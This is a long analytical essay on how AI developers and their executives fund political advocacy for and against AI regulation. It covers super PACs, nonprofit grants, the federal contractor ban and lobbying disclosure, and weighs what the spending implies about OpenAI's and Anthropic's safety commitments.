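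Tax law is less clear. Transformer notes that the IRS would not necessarily treat such an advertisement as political activity, because it does not directly tell viewers how to vote. That is correct, but under a 2004 ruling the IRS also considers whether an advertisement appears close to an election, targets voters in a particular contest, or raises an issue that divides the candidates. It is more lenient when an advertisement concerns a specific upcoming vote and names the politician only as someone who can act on it. The request to call Gottheimer makes this advertisement look like lobbying, but it also praises "leaders like" him and, in the wording Transformer quotes, mentions no bill, which makes it look more like a campaign advertisement.

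Public First Action could therefore make a fair case for classifying the cost of this advertisement as public education, though an IRS examiner could disagree. Its public return will show only a total for election spending, so readers won't be able to tell how it classified the advertisement. Leading the Future's affiliate Build American AI is also a 501(c)(4) and has the same discretion in classifying its spending.

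### The contractor ban

A company that sells to the federal government faces a stricter rule. The statute, GovInfo's *Contributions by Government contractors*, bans political contributions by anyone who enters into a contract with the United States or one of its agencies. The regulation, eCFR's *Federal Contractors*, covers contracts for services, supplies, equipment, land and buildings that the government pays for with money appropriated by Congress.

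The ban starts when negotiations begin or the government asks for bids, whichever comes first, and lasts until the work is complete or negotiations end, whichever comes later. It can therefore apply to a company that never wins a contract. The FEC's *Federal government contractors (2024)* confirms that the ban covers both gifts to super PACs and a company's own independent expenditures.

Companies with small federal contracts are also barred from giving to super PACs. When the oil refiner Marathon argued that its federal contract was trivial beside its total revenue, the FEC replied that the law has no exception for small amounts, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Before Contributing to a Super PAC* (2022). The penalties are modest, though. The first contractor the FEC fined for giving to a super PAC had contributed $200,000 and paid $34,000, the National Law Review reported.

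The largest gap concerns corporate groups. In 2014 the FEC considered a complaint about a gift from Chevron to the Congressional Leadership Fund, a super PAC. Chevron did not deny that its corporate family had federal contracts. The FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* records its argument that the parent company, which made the gift, sold nothing itself and mainly owned shares in other companies. The commissioners voted 5 to 1 to dismiss the complaint. Inside Political Law's *In Chevron Case FEC Brings Clarity to the Federal Contractor Ban* (2014) explains that the contractor was several layers of subsidiaries below the parent, and that the FEC had long allowed such parents to give. To do so, a parent must be a genuinely separate legal entity and have enough money from sources other than the contractor to cover the gift.

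Public Citizen, the consumer group that brought the complaint, said the decision "essentially guts the law", because any business can have a subsidiary hold the contracts while the parent donates. The criticism seems right about incentives, since officials who award contracts know which companies belong together. The group petitioned for a new rule later that year, but the FEC still looks only at the legal entity that signed the contract.

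In mid-2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's was in the name of a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector LLC. If that were OpenAI's only federal agreement, the parent company could make a good argument, based on the Chevron decision, that it could fund a super PAC. A developer that signs federal contracts in its own name could not make that argument.

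Under the ban on contributions by federal contractors, a contractor's stockholders, officers and employees may still contribute from their personal assets, according to the eCFR. A contractor may also run a company PAC, which Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* describes as expressly lawful. The ban also exempts state and local elections, so it would not stop a company from funding a committee that works only on state races, as Meta's committees do in Texas and California.

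The ban also doesn't apply to money given for purposes other than influencing a federal election, so a contractor can fund a nonprofit's policy work. Anthropic did not reveal that its grant to Public First Action excludes federal elections until Transformer asked whether the grant complied with the ban.

This weakens two inferences that outsiders might draw. An executive who gives personally may be trying to keep the company's name off the donation, but may also be using the only lawful way to make a large gift. A developer that gives nothing to super PACs from its treasury may only be obeying the law, so the lack of such gifts is weak evidence of political restraint.

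### What lobbying reports show

Lobbying is the one kind of political spending that the company itself usually has to report. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company with its own lobbyists files a report every quarter, as does each outside lobbying firm it hires. The report, Form LD-2, lists the total spent to the nearest $10,000, the names of the lobbyists, the issues and bills they worked on, and the chambers of Congress or federal agencies they contacted.

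The lobbying disclosure form does not show whether a company supported or opposed a bill, so a developer that lobbied for a safety bill and one that lobbied against it would both just list the bill's number. The form also omits which members of Congress the lobbyists met and how much the company spent on each issue.

In *Feeling the Elephant*, the blogger cainhillier tried to use these reports to map lobbying on AI and found many of them too vague. One report shows that Microsoft paid a Washington firm $60,000 in the last quarter of 2024. A single entry covers AI, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance and the law on websites' liability for what users post, and other parts of the report deal with antitrust and patents. Outsiders can't tell how much of the $60,000 went to lobbying on AI. Searching by keyword helped little, because "safety" could refer to children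 online, and most of the filings on federal preemption were about banks.

Federal lobbying reports also leave out most grassroots campaigns. The Lobbying Disclosure Act covers direct contacts with officials, so a company can pay for advertisements that ask the public to call Congress without reporting the cost as lobbying. Some companies instead use a method based on the tax code, which includes grassroots and state lobbying in the total. Two developers' totals may therefore not be comparable even if both are accurate. An outsider tracking developers' lobbying on state AI bills has to check each state's register, and the rules vary by state.

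Trade associations also make it harder to trace lobbying to individual companies. An association must report its own lobbying and identify member organisations that pay more than $5,000 in a quarter and take an active part in directing that lobbying. It does not have to report what each member pays in dues or which members wanted the position it took.

### The Delaware companies

Leading the Future's super PACs name their donors, but the watchdog Campaign Legal Center has accused two of them of concealing whom they pay. Its complaint, filed on 5 May 2026, targets American Mission, the network's Republican arm, and Think Big, its Democratic arm. By then, Think Big had paid about $6.5 million, or 96.8% of its spending, to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had paid more than $4.1 million, or 94.4% of its spending, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs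 Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) also reported the allegation.

Both companies were formed in Delaware on 30 October 2025. Both use mail centres in Nevada as their addresses, and neither has a website. Summit Ridge's only other known client is a Florida committee that Leading the Future funds, and Lantern appears to have no other client. Yet the super PACs reported buying a wide range of services from them, including polling, television advertising, text messages and, in Summit Ridge's case, banking fees.

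By late October the total had passed $30 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), a summary of Sledge's reporting for The Intercept. The summary gives $17.4 million for Summit Ridge and $21.3 million for Lantern. The Lantern figure is uncertain because it is identical to Sledge's total for both AI networks' spending on the Bores race, and one of the two may be misplaced.

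The complaint relies on 52 U.S.C. 30104(b)(5)(A), which requires a political committee to report the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose. Committees don't normally have to list their vendors' subcontractors. The FEC decided this in 1983 for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, noting that the vendor was separate from the campaign, negotiated with it at arm's length and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that none of this is true of Lantern or Summit Ridge.

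The FEC has enforced the rule before. Woody Jenkins, a 1996 Senate candidate in Louisiana, paid a telephone company through another vendor to hide the company's connection to the white supremacist David Duke, and he admitted it. Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign paid an Iowa state senator through a vendor he did no work for. Campaign Legal Center's evidence against the AI super PACs, by contrast, is circumstantial, and the group acknowledges that public records don't show who runs the two companies.

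In 2022, however, three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint against MAGA PAC, partly because they thought a committee has to report subcontractors only when the vendor is "merely a conduit". Campaign Legal Center considers this view legally wrong and has challenged the dismissal in court. If the commissioners' view prevails, the group would have to show that Lantern and Summit Ridge did little except pass money on.

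According to Bot Mutiny, Leading the Future defended its tactics as legal in a statement to Wired, though it did not answer The Intercept's request for comment.

The FEC has not ruled on the complaint and could not have, because enforcement needs the approval of four commissioners and it has had fewer than that since April 2025. It now has two, and a backlog of more than 300 cases, nearly a third of them close to the five-year deadline for penalties (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The Senate was due to vote on 7 December 2026 on two Republican nominees who would bring the number back to four (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). Even then, an investigation would need all four votes, two from each party. Those may be hard to get, since partisan division had blocked almost 30 investigations of Trump's campaign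 that the agency's own lawyers had recommended, according to ABC News' *A new mystery firm enters Trump's orbit*.

If the allegation is true, the super PACs hid their pollsters and advertising firms, not their donors. Campaign Legal Center suggests that the vendors may have wanted to avoid publicity for opposing AI regulation or worried that working for a network active in both parties would upset their usual clients. Either motive would reflect on the people who manage the network, but would reveal little about the intentions of OpenAI or any other developer unless a funder had known of the arrangement or asked for it.

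### What an outsider can find out

| Channel | What an outsider can learn | What an outsider cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Direct lobbying | Quarterly spending, lobbyists' names, issues and bills, and the chambers and agencies contacted | The company's position, the officials it met, the amount per issue, and the cost of most grassroots campaigns |
| Trade associations | The association's own lobbying, and some of the members that direct it | Each company's dues, and which members wanted the association's position |
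| Company PACs | Contributors above $200 and every candidate supported | Why the company chose those candidates |
| Super PACs | Donors above $200, and the races where the money went | Who funded a donor that is itself a nonprofit, some donors' names until after the vote, and most subcontractors |
| 501(c)(4) groups | Annual totals, grants and the size of large gifts, often many months late | Most donors' names, the terms of their gifts, and how the group classified a particular advertisement |
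| Personal gifts | The donor's name, employer and amount, if the gift went to a candidate, PAC or super PAC | Most gifts to nonprofits, and whether the employer had any part in the decision |

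## Does the money behind Leading the Future count against OpenAI's commitments?

OpenAI says it has never given money to a super PAC, but its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have given $25 million to Leading the Future. That is about a third of the $75.8 million that the network's main super PAC had received by the end of June 2026, according to Fearn's *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (2026). The gift is evidence about OpenAI's safety promises only as far as Brockman's political choices indicate how the company will act.

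### The launch and OpenAI's part in it

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, planning to spend $100 million supporting friendly candidates from both parties. Besides Brockman, its early supporters included Andreessen Horowitz, Perplexity, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the investor Ron Conway, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz* (2025). The political operatives Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt run it. Vlasto used to work for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, and Moffatt was a digital director for the Republican Mitt Romney.

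The founders hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, for which Vlasto is also a spokesman. In 2024 Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of cryptocurrency, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in a California Senate primary. Vlasto and Moffatt said that a "vast force" was trying to slow AI down and burden it with a patchwork of rules, and that their network would be "the counterforce".

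Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks the network might not exist if Anthropic had not promoted state AI laws, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. But Brockman told Wired that he was increasing his own political spending because public opinion was turning against AI, according to Gizmodo.

Greg and Anna Brockman each gave $12.5 million, for a total of $25 million. Leading the Future had told the public to expect $25 million from them in 2025 and another $25 million in 2026.

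Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was also one of several people who advised on creating the super PACs and their affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. People in AI policy circles believe Lehane picked Vlasto as co-leader, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked. OpenAI accepts that the founders consulted Lehane but says he is not currently involved.

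On 1 June 2026, after months of questions about its connection to Leading the Future, OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*. The company wrote that it had not donated to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded PAC. It described the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal, and said that it neither directed the group nor had "visibility into their operations". It also wrote, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views."

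All of this may well be true, but OpenAI left out Lehane's part in setting up the group. OpenAI denied directing Leading the Future in the present tense, which does not cover the months when the founders were choosing leaders and a strategy. Its claim about donations mentioned super PACs and candidates but not nonprofits. A spokesperson later told Transformer that neither OpenAI nor the Brockmans had given to the nonprofit Build American AI.

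OpenAI asked readers to judge its policy views by "what we say and do publicly". That is a fair request, but public statements and actions are less useful for judging a voluntary promise, since outsiders mostly worry about decisions a company makes in private.

### A "corporate funder" with "a say"

Four weeks before that statement, Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, had described the relationship differently. He told Transformer in a text message on 3 May that four entities funded the project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". When asked later how the network divided its work, he wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", but that the funders dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, who ran Leading the Future, which funded Build American AI.

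Leading the Future's spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made its decisions. An OpenAI spokesperson had said that the company had "not provided funding or any support" to either group.

Most likely, Leamer was using "OpenAI" as shorthand for the Brockmans. Super PACs have to name their donors, and Leamer said the money reached Build American AI through the super PAC. But if OpenAI had paid the nonprofit directly, no public filing would have to name it, so outsiders have only the two organisations' word about this. Leamer's remark about who has a say is also weak evidence, because Leamer said the funders talked to other people.

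The messages still have some value as evidence because the person running the network's policy advertising evidently thought of OpenAI as one of the interests behind it. Staff who believe that may try to please the company without instructions from it, and OpenAI could then truthfully deny directing them.

OpenAI's claim that it had not provided "any support" is harder to defend. Advice from the head of a company's political operation is support, and it may be valuable to a new political group.

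### Paid influencers and anonymous accounts

OpenAI also said in its June statement that political groups working on AI should "be honest about whom they represent" and should not use astroturfing, which means disguising a paid campaign as spontaneous public opinion.

Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous X accounts, which the watchdog group The Midas Project and the journalist Taylor Lorenz had exposed. Lorenz had earlier uncovered a campaign, linked to Leading the Future, that paid influencers to spread anti-China messages. According to Transformer, the agency running that campaign told Lorenz that the agency reported directly to Vlasto.

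Build American AI could blame the anonymous accounts on a careless contractor. The influencer campaign is harder to explain that way if the agency's account is right, because Vlasto is one of the two people who run the whole network. The group that OpenAI's president helped to fund therefore behaved badly by OpenAI's own standard. Lehane came close to conceding this when he told the newsletter WP Intelligence that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics".

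There is no evidence that OpenAI or Brockman asked for any of it. The other side may have used similar methods. *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election*, by Nguyen (2026), says a Politico investigation found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts promoting Leading the Future's main target in New York. Politico found signs that the accounts were connected to You Can Push Back, a super PAC created by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. The super PAC declined to comment.

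### New York's 12th District

That target was Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's law imposing safety and reporting requirements on the largest AI developers. In 2026 he ran for the Manhattan seat in Congress that Jerry Nadler was giving up. The district is so Democratic that the winner of the June primary was almost certain to win in November. His main rivals were Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, and Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family.

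Think Big, the Democratic arm of Leading the Future's network, began attacking Bores in 2025 and continued on television, by text message and by mail. Groups that favoured AI safeguards responded with advertisements promoting him. Nguyen writes that Bores had not planned to make AI safety the centre of his campaign, but that the competing super PACs labelled him the AI safety candidate.

News outlets' totals for AI money in this race range from $2.55 million to $27.83 million, mainly because they were counted on different dates and include different committees. The lowest figure is from Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*, which covered an early stage of the contest. Transformer's campaign finance tracker, which draws on FEC filings, showed $9.67 million later, but still before the primary. The table compares that snapshot with the approximate final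 spending.

| Super PAC | Position on Bores | Snapshot before the primary | Approximate final spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Leading the Future's network) | Against | $4.17 million | $8.15 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First's network) | For | $3.01 million | $15 million |
| Dream NYC | For | $0.58 million | $2.48 million |
| You Can Push Back | For | $1.90 million | $1.9 million |
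| Total | | $9.67 million | $27.5 million |

The final figure for Think Big comes from Nguyen, and the one for Dream NYC comes from Fearn. The $15 million is Stan's post-election estimate for Public First's entire network. Assuming that You Can Push Back spent nothing more after the snapshot, the three pro-Bores figures add up to $19.4 million, which matches Nguyen's total for that side.

Nguyen's total of $27.83 million is about $0.3 million higher than the table's. The $250,000 that Guardrails Alliance pledged to spend on Bores shortly before the vote may account for most of the difference. Sledge's figure of $21.3 million covers only the two main networks, but it is still nearly $2 million below the sum of Stan's figures for them. None of these totals includes the $10 million that former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed in support of Lasher, because it was not AI money.

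About 70% of the AI money in the race supported the candidate who wanted stricter rules. Headlines about a battle between OpenAI and Anthropic gave OpenAI a larger role than the filings support, because Think Big's money came from Leading the Future, whose largest funders were Andreessen Horowitz's founders and the Brockmans.

Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote, a few thousand votes ahead of Bores. It was an odd victory for Leading the Future. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network attacked him, and argued that the backlash had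 nearly put him in Congress.

Leading the Future spent its $8 million badly if it wanted a representative who opposed AI regulation. Kovacevich suggests another aim: warning other politicians that they will become targets if they push for AI rules without the industry's input. That would be more troubling evidence about the donors, because the RAISE Act requires much the same kind of safety planning and reporting that large developers have already promised. Targeting its author as a warning to others looks like an attempt to discourage laws that would make companies keep their promises.

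Brockman may not have chosen Bores as a target. Pho and Waldron (2026) write in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that he "really didn't want" Bores to win, but a donation to the network can't establish that. Leading the Future says that Moffatt and Vlasto decide where the money goes, and Brockman said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. But the network named New York as one of its first four states when it launched, so anyone who gave it $25 million could have expected it to oppose politicians like Bores.

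### The response inside OpenAI

Some of the sharpest objections came from OpenAI's own staff. One employee told Transformer that staff pressed Lehane at a tense meeting in May 2026 to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC. Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the public statement for staff on 1 June.

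The statement reassured some of them. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy that OpenAI had published it and that he disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Another researcher, Shantanu Jain, pointed out that staff could now show the statement to congressional aides.

Ten days later Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt "terrible about the fact that LTF [Leading the Future] keeps reflecting on the company" and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that he also said he had been thinking hard about "how to turn the ship on it".

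In that line, Brockman may have meant only the damage to OpenAI's reputation. If he meant the super PAC itself, he thought a large donor could change what it did, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made its decisions.

Employees also gave their own money to the other side. Fearn reports that seven current OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, the tech workers' super PAC that formed partly to counter Leading the Future. People who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about another $220,000 directly to three candidates who favoured AI safeguards: Bores, the California state senator Scott Wiener, and Manny Rutinel.

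One person, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, accounts for a large part of this. A research engineer who has worked on reducing AI's harms to society, he gave at least $428,000: $200,000 each to Guardrails Alliance and Dream NYC, and $28,000 to the three candidates. Wolfe and two other researchers, Julie Steele and Gabriel Wu, gave Guardrails $5,000 each. The filings therefore don't show widespread opposition among employees, and Guardrails had raised only about $742,000 by the end of June, roughly 1% of Leading the Future's receipts.

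The gifts are more interesting than their totals suggest because several of the donors study the risks of OpenAI's own models. Cerón Uribe told Wired that without binding rules for private companies, four years of work on safety might come to nothing. Someone sure that OpenAI would keep its promises voluntarily would have less reason to spend $428,000 on getting such rules. Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, also drew a more positive conclusion, telling Fearn that the gifts suggested OpenAI's employees felt able to oppose their leaders openly.

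Brockman never publicly announced that he had changed his mind. Stan (2026) recounts in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Leading the Future told The New York Times in February to expect the second $25 million by the end of March. The super PAC raised $25 million in the first quarter, but Axios found that all of it came from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. Brockman didn't give in the second quarter either. The Times reported the Slack message on 30 September, nearly four months after he sent it.

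The withdrawal shows little about what Brockman thinks of regulation, because the reason he gave was the distraction to OpenAI. It does suggest that employees have some power over their leaders, since Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside the company for his reversal. That is a modest reason to put more trust in OpenAI's promises, because researchers it would struggle to replace might be able to make it delay a dangerous model, which outsiders cannot do. Still, it would be much harder for the company to give up months of revenue from a new product than it was for Brockman to withdraw a donation that had become an embarrassment.

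Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview that Politico ran on 5 October that AI companies' spending on the midterms was plainly not working, according to the Russian translation, ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026). He argued that money in politics would not make people like the technology, and that the industry needed to deal with the problems that worried them. He also tried to distance OpenAI from the Silicon Valley investors who were paying to block strict rules, including through Leading the Future.

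Altman had good reason to think the money was backfiring. Yildirim reports that in September about a hundred Democratic campaign staffers had signed an open letter urging party leaders to refuse Leading the Future's money. But Altman was objecting that the spending didn't work, not that its aims were wrong, and his objection would have had much less force if the network had been popular and successful.

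### Is a president's gift evidence about the company?

Brockman's gift scores high on the attribution test because he helps run the company that made the promises. He is OpenAI's president and a co-founder, and he signed the White House accord on its behalf. A wave of executive departures in the summer of 2026 increased his power. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that he was becoming more involved at every level of the company, and The Verge's *OpenAI's executive exodus has one big winner* described him as effectively its day-to-day operational leader.

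If OpenAI ever has to choose between a profitable release and a costly safeguard, Brockman will probably take part in the decision, and he will bring the same beliefs about regulation that he had when he donated. The law distinguishes personal gifts from company gifts for good reasons, but outsiders trying to predict a decision care about who is making it.

Critics outside OpenAI have made this connection. Rozen reports that Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion is". Blaettler works for a rival group, so the suspicion is predictable. Bruce Freed runs the Center for Political Accountability, a nonprofit that promotes oversight of corporate political spending. He was more measured, telling Fearn that boards should consider the reputational consequences when an executive's personal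 giving overlaps with the company's regulatory interests.

One reply from OpenAI's defenders is that its employees gave to both sides. They might ask why Brockman's money should count as OpenAI's if Cerón Uribe's doesn't. But Cerón Uribe is a research engineer and doesn't run the company. The employees' gifts are useful evidence of what people who know the models think, but they reveal much less about what the leadership will do. Anyone who accepts this reasoning also has to give Anthropic some credit for Dario Amodei's $1 million gift to Public First PAC, because he leads the company.

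The timing gives OpenAI a better defence. The Brockmans made their gift in 2025, before the accord and before OpenAI began to support bills requiring independent audits. They could not get the money back when the company's position changed, and they gave no more. Rozen reported in October 2026 that the network was spending millions in at least 48 congressional races, but Moffatt and Vlasto's decisions that autumn are poor evidence of what Brockman wanted by then.

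Brockman also shares decisions with Altman and the board, and Altman has publicly disowned the network. OpenAI openly argues for lighter rules than Anthropic does, so a gift to a group with similar views need not conceal anything. Altman told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, though not the most serious risks, such as losing control of AI, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (2026). People can sincerely hold that view and still keep their promises.

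The Brockmans may also not have specifically wanted to weaken safety law, since the network's programme was broad. Michigan Public reports that the network funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

A president's gift is weaker evidence about whether a company will keep its promises if the gift may not reflect the company's plans. Bayes' rule can be used to estimate how much weaker. Suppose, as before, that 20% of promise-keepers and 60% of promise-breakers fund opponents of regulation. A gift that certainly reflected the company's plans would then lower the estimated chance that it will keep its promises from 50% to 25%. Now suppose there is only an even chance that the gift reflects those plans, and that presidents acting purely for themselves make such gifts at 40% of both kinds of firm. The rates become 30% for the keepers and 50% for the breakers, and the estimate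 falls to about 38%.

In Brockman's case the chance is probably better than even, given his position and Lehane's help at the founding. With these invented rates, the estimate is then in the lower thirties, before allowing for the gift's age and what OpenAI has done since. Someone who thinks honest companies often have good reasons to fund such a group would lower the estimate less. So the gift counts against OpenAI's commitments, but it is far from showing that the company will break them.

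The third test, concealment, adds a little more. To their credit, the Brockmans gave to a super PAC, where anyone could see their names, instead of to the nonprofit, which could have hidden them. OpenAI's own account was less complete, since it omitted Lehane's role. This matters for its safety promises because outsiders depend on OpenAI to report what its models can do and what goes wrong with them. They have some reason to be bothered when it describes an awkward relationship accurately but leaves out the most awkward part.

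### Being pro-AI without being against regulation

Brockman answered the charge of hypocrisy by writing in a 2025 post on X, quoted by Rozen, that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation." Leading the Future makes a similar argument. Its spokesperson says it wants a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework", and after the New York primary Vlasto said it would back candidates who supported one "with strong and smart guardrails".

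Taken at face value, this position is compatible with everything in the September accord. A single federal law could both require independent audits and override state laws. Some of the candidates the network supports fit this description reasonably well. Andy Barr, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Kentucky, said he favoured a federal law that would block state AI rules, which leaves open how strict the federal rules would be. Two others, Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Amanda McKinney in Washington state, said on their websites that they opposed "heavy-handed" regulation, a position few politicians would disagree with.

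In 2025 Leading the Future and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption, the easier half of the network's programme. Blocking state laws has an immediate effect, whereas a strong national framework has to get through a Congress that has not managed to pass one. If preemption passed and the framework did not, developers would be constrained only by their own promises.

By mid-2026 the network had softened its position. Build American AI endorsed SB 315, an Illinois safety bill, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions of dollars against Bores, who co-wrote it. The network gave up little by endorsing them. The Illinois legislature had already passed SB 315, the RAISE Act was already law, and the network kept paying to elect candidates who opposed strict rules. It could have shown it was serious by endorsing the bills while legislators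 were still deciding, or by ending its attacks on Bores.

The endorsements are better evidence of who influences the network. Build American AI backed the Illinois bill shortly after OpenAI did, as Transformer points out, and OpenAI had also begun to describe the RAISE Act as a possible model for federal law. The American Innovators Network, another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed both measures. Leading the Future thus moved away from the position associated with its largest funders and towards OpenAI's.

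Leading the Future may just have been responding to public opinion, as OpenAI was. But if the network came to support state safety laws because OpenAI changed its policy, OpenAI deserves credit for that support, but that influence also makes it harder to argue that the company bears no responsibility for the network's earlier campaign against those laws.

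## Does paying for pro-regulation advocacy make Anthropic's commitments more credible?

Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, in two gifts, to support stricter AI rules. If paying to defeat a safety law is a reason to doubt a developer's promises, paying to promote such laws should be a reason to believe them. The strength of that reason depends partly on what the gifts cost Anthropic, and partly on whether the company privately asks lawmakers for the same rules it pays others to promote publicly.

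### Two gifts of $20 million

Anthropic (2026) announced the first gift on 12 February 2026. It argued mainly that "vast resources" had gone to political groups opposing AI safeguards, while there were few organised efforts on the other side. It also cited a poll in which 69% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The company said Public First Action would press for transparency from frontier developers, export controls on AI chips, and rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks. The group would also support a federal framework, but oppose preemption of state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards".

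By the time of its second gift, on 21 July, Anthropic was calling for stronger regulation. It now considered transparency insufficient because models were improving so quickly (Anthropic, 2026). Its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and the company had released it only to selected cyber defenders. In its July post, Anthropic said that governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties, and slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

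Those requests came from the Advanced AI Framework, a policy proposal Anthropic had published in June. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework would require frontier developers to publish summaries of their test results and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

Anthropic made its first gift in the same month that it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause development. Both decisions could reflect a single policy, since the company stopped promising to act alone and started funding a campaign to make every developer act. Anthropic may also have replaced a potentially expensive commitment with a cheaper gift, since it gave $20 million and a pause could have cost billions.

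### The restriction on the first gift

Journalists assumed that the February money would pay for campaigning. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) and Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) both made this assumption in their headlines. A week later, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) described the committee supporting Alex Bores as "backed by Anthropic".

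In April, Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the contractor ban. Anthropic disclosed in its reply that it had barred the use of the money to influence federal elections.

The February announcement contained nothing false. It described the gift as support for "public education about AI", and a careful reader might have wondered what that excluded. But neither Anthropic nor Public First Action corrected two months of mistaken coverage. Transformer argues that the mistake probably helped Public First Action, because politicians and other donors saw what looked like a credible counterweight to Leading the Future, backed by a fast-growing company. Transformer thought the group might be a "paper tiger" without Anthropic's money for elections.

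Anthropic's description of the restriction has also become broader. In April, Anthropic mentioned only federal elections, the only ones the contractor ban covers. In July, it said that neither gift could be used to influence an election for "federal, state, or local office". If the first gift had the broader terms from the start, Anthropic went further than the ban required. Outsiders would need to see the grant agreement to know whether the terms changed or only the description did.

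### How an education grant can pay for elections

A restricted donation may still affect elections, even if the nonprofit strictly observes the restriction. Suppose a nonprofit has $40 million and plans to spend $25 million on public education and $15 million on election work. Under the usual reading of the primary-purpose test, it may spend just under $20 million on elections. If a donor then gives it $20 million for education only, its budget rises to $60 million and its limit on election spending rises to just under $30 million.

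The nonprofit can use the grant to pay for $20 million of education it was going to provide anyway, which frees $20 million of its unrestricted money for something else.

| | Education | Elections |
|---|---|---|
| Plan before the grant | $25 million | $15 million |
| After the grant, with election plans unchanged | $45 million | $15 million |
| After the grant, with as much election work as the ceiling allows | Just over $30 million | Just under $30 million |

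In the last row, the nonprofit has spent the whole grant on education, as the donor required. Yet its election budget has almost doubled, while its education budget has grown by only about $5 million. In effect, three quarters of the grant paid for elections. A donor could prevent this by requiring the nonprofit to add the grant to its existing education budget. Anthropic mentions no such condition in either of its announcements.

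Public First Action's accounts are too opaque to tell whether it moved money in this way. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded the group, said in February that it had raised nearly $50 million. A spokesperson did not answer when Transformer asked whether the nonprofit or its super PACs had raised that money, and how much of it the group could spend on elections.

Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* reports that the group later claimed to have raised more than $80 million. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had still given only its first $20 million. If both figures are right, other donors had provided more than $60 million, which is hard to reconcile with the description of the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic in Citation Needed's *Public First*. The group doesn't have to name its other donors,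 so outsiders can't easily tell which account is right.

Citation Needed counts $23.3 million in election spending by the three linked super PACs, more than half of it for Bores. With $60 million from other donors, Public First Action could have paid for all of that and stayed under the ceiling without Anthropic's help, as long as those donors had not restricted their gifts too. Anthropic's money probably still helped the election work indirectly, by covering advertisements and salaries that the group would otherwise have paid for from its general funds. The public figures don't show how much it helped.

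### Gifts from executives and staff

Anthropic's staff can openly pay for election work. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First PAC in May, and five other Anthropic employees gave it more than $2 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

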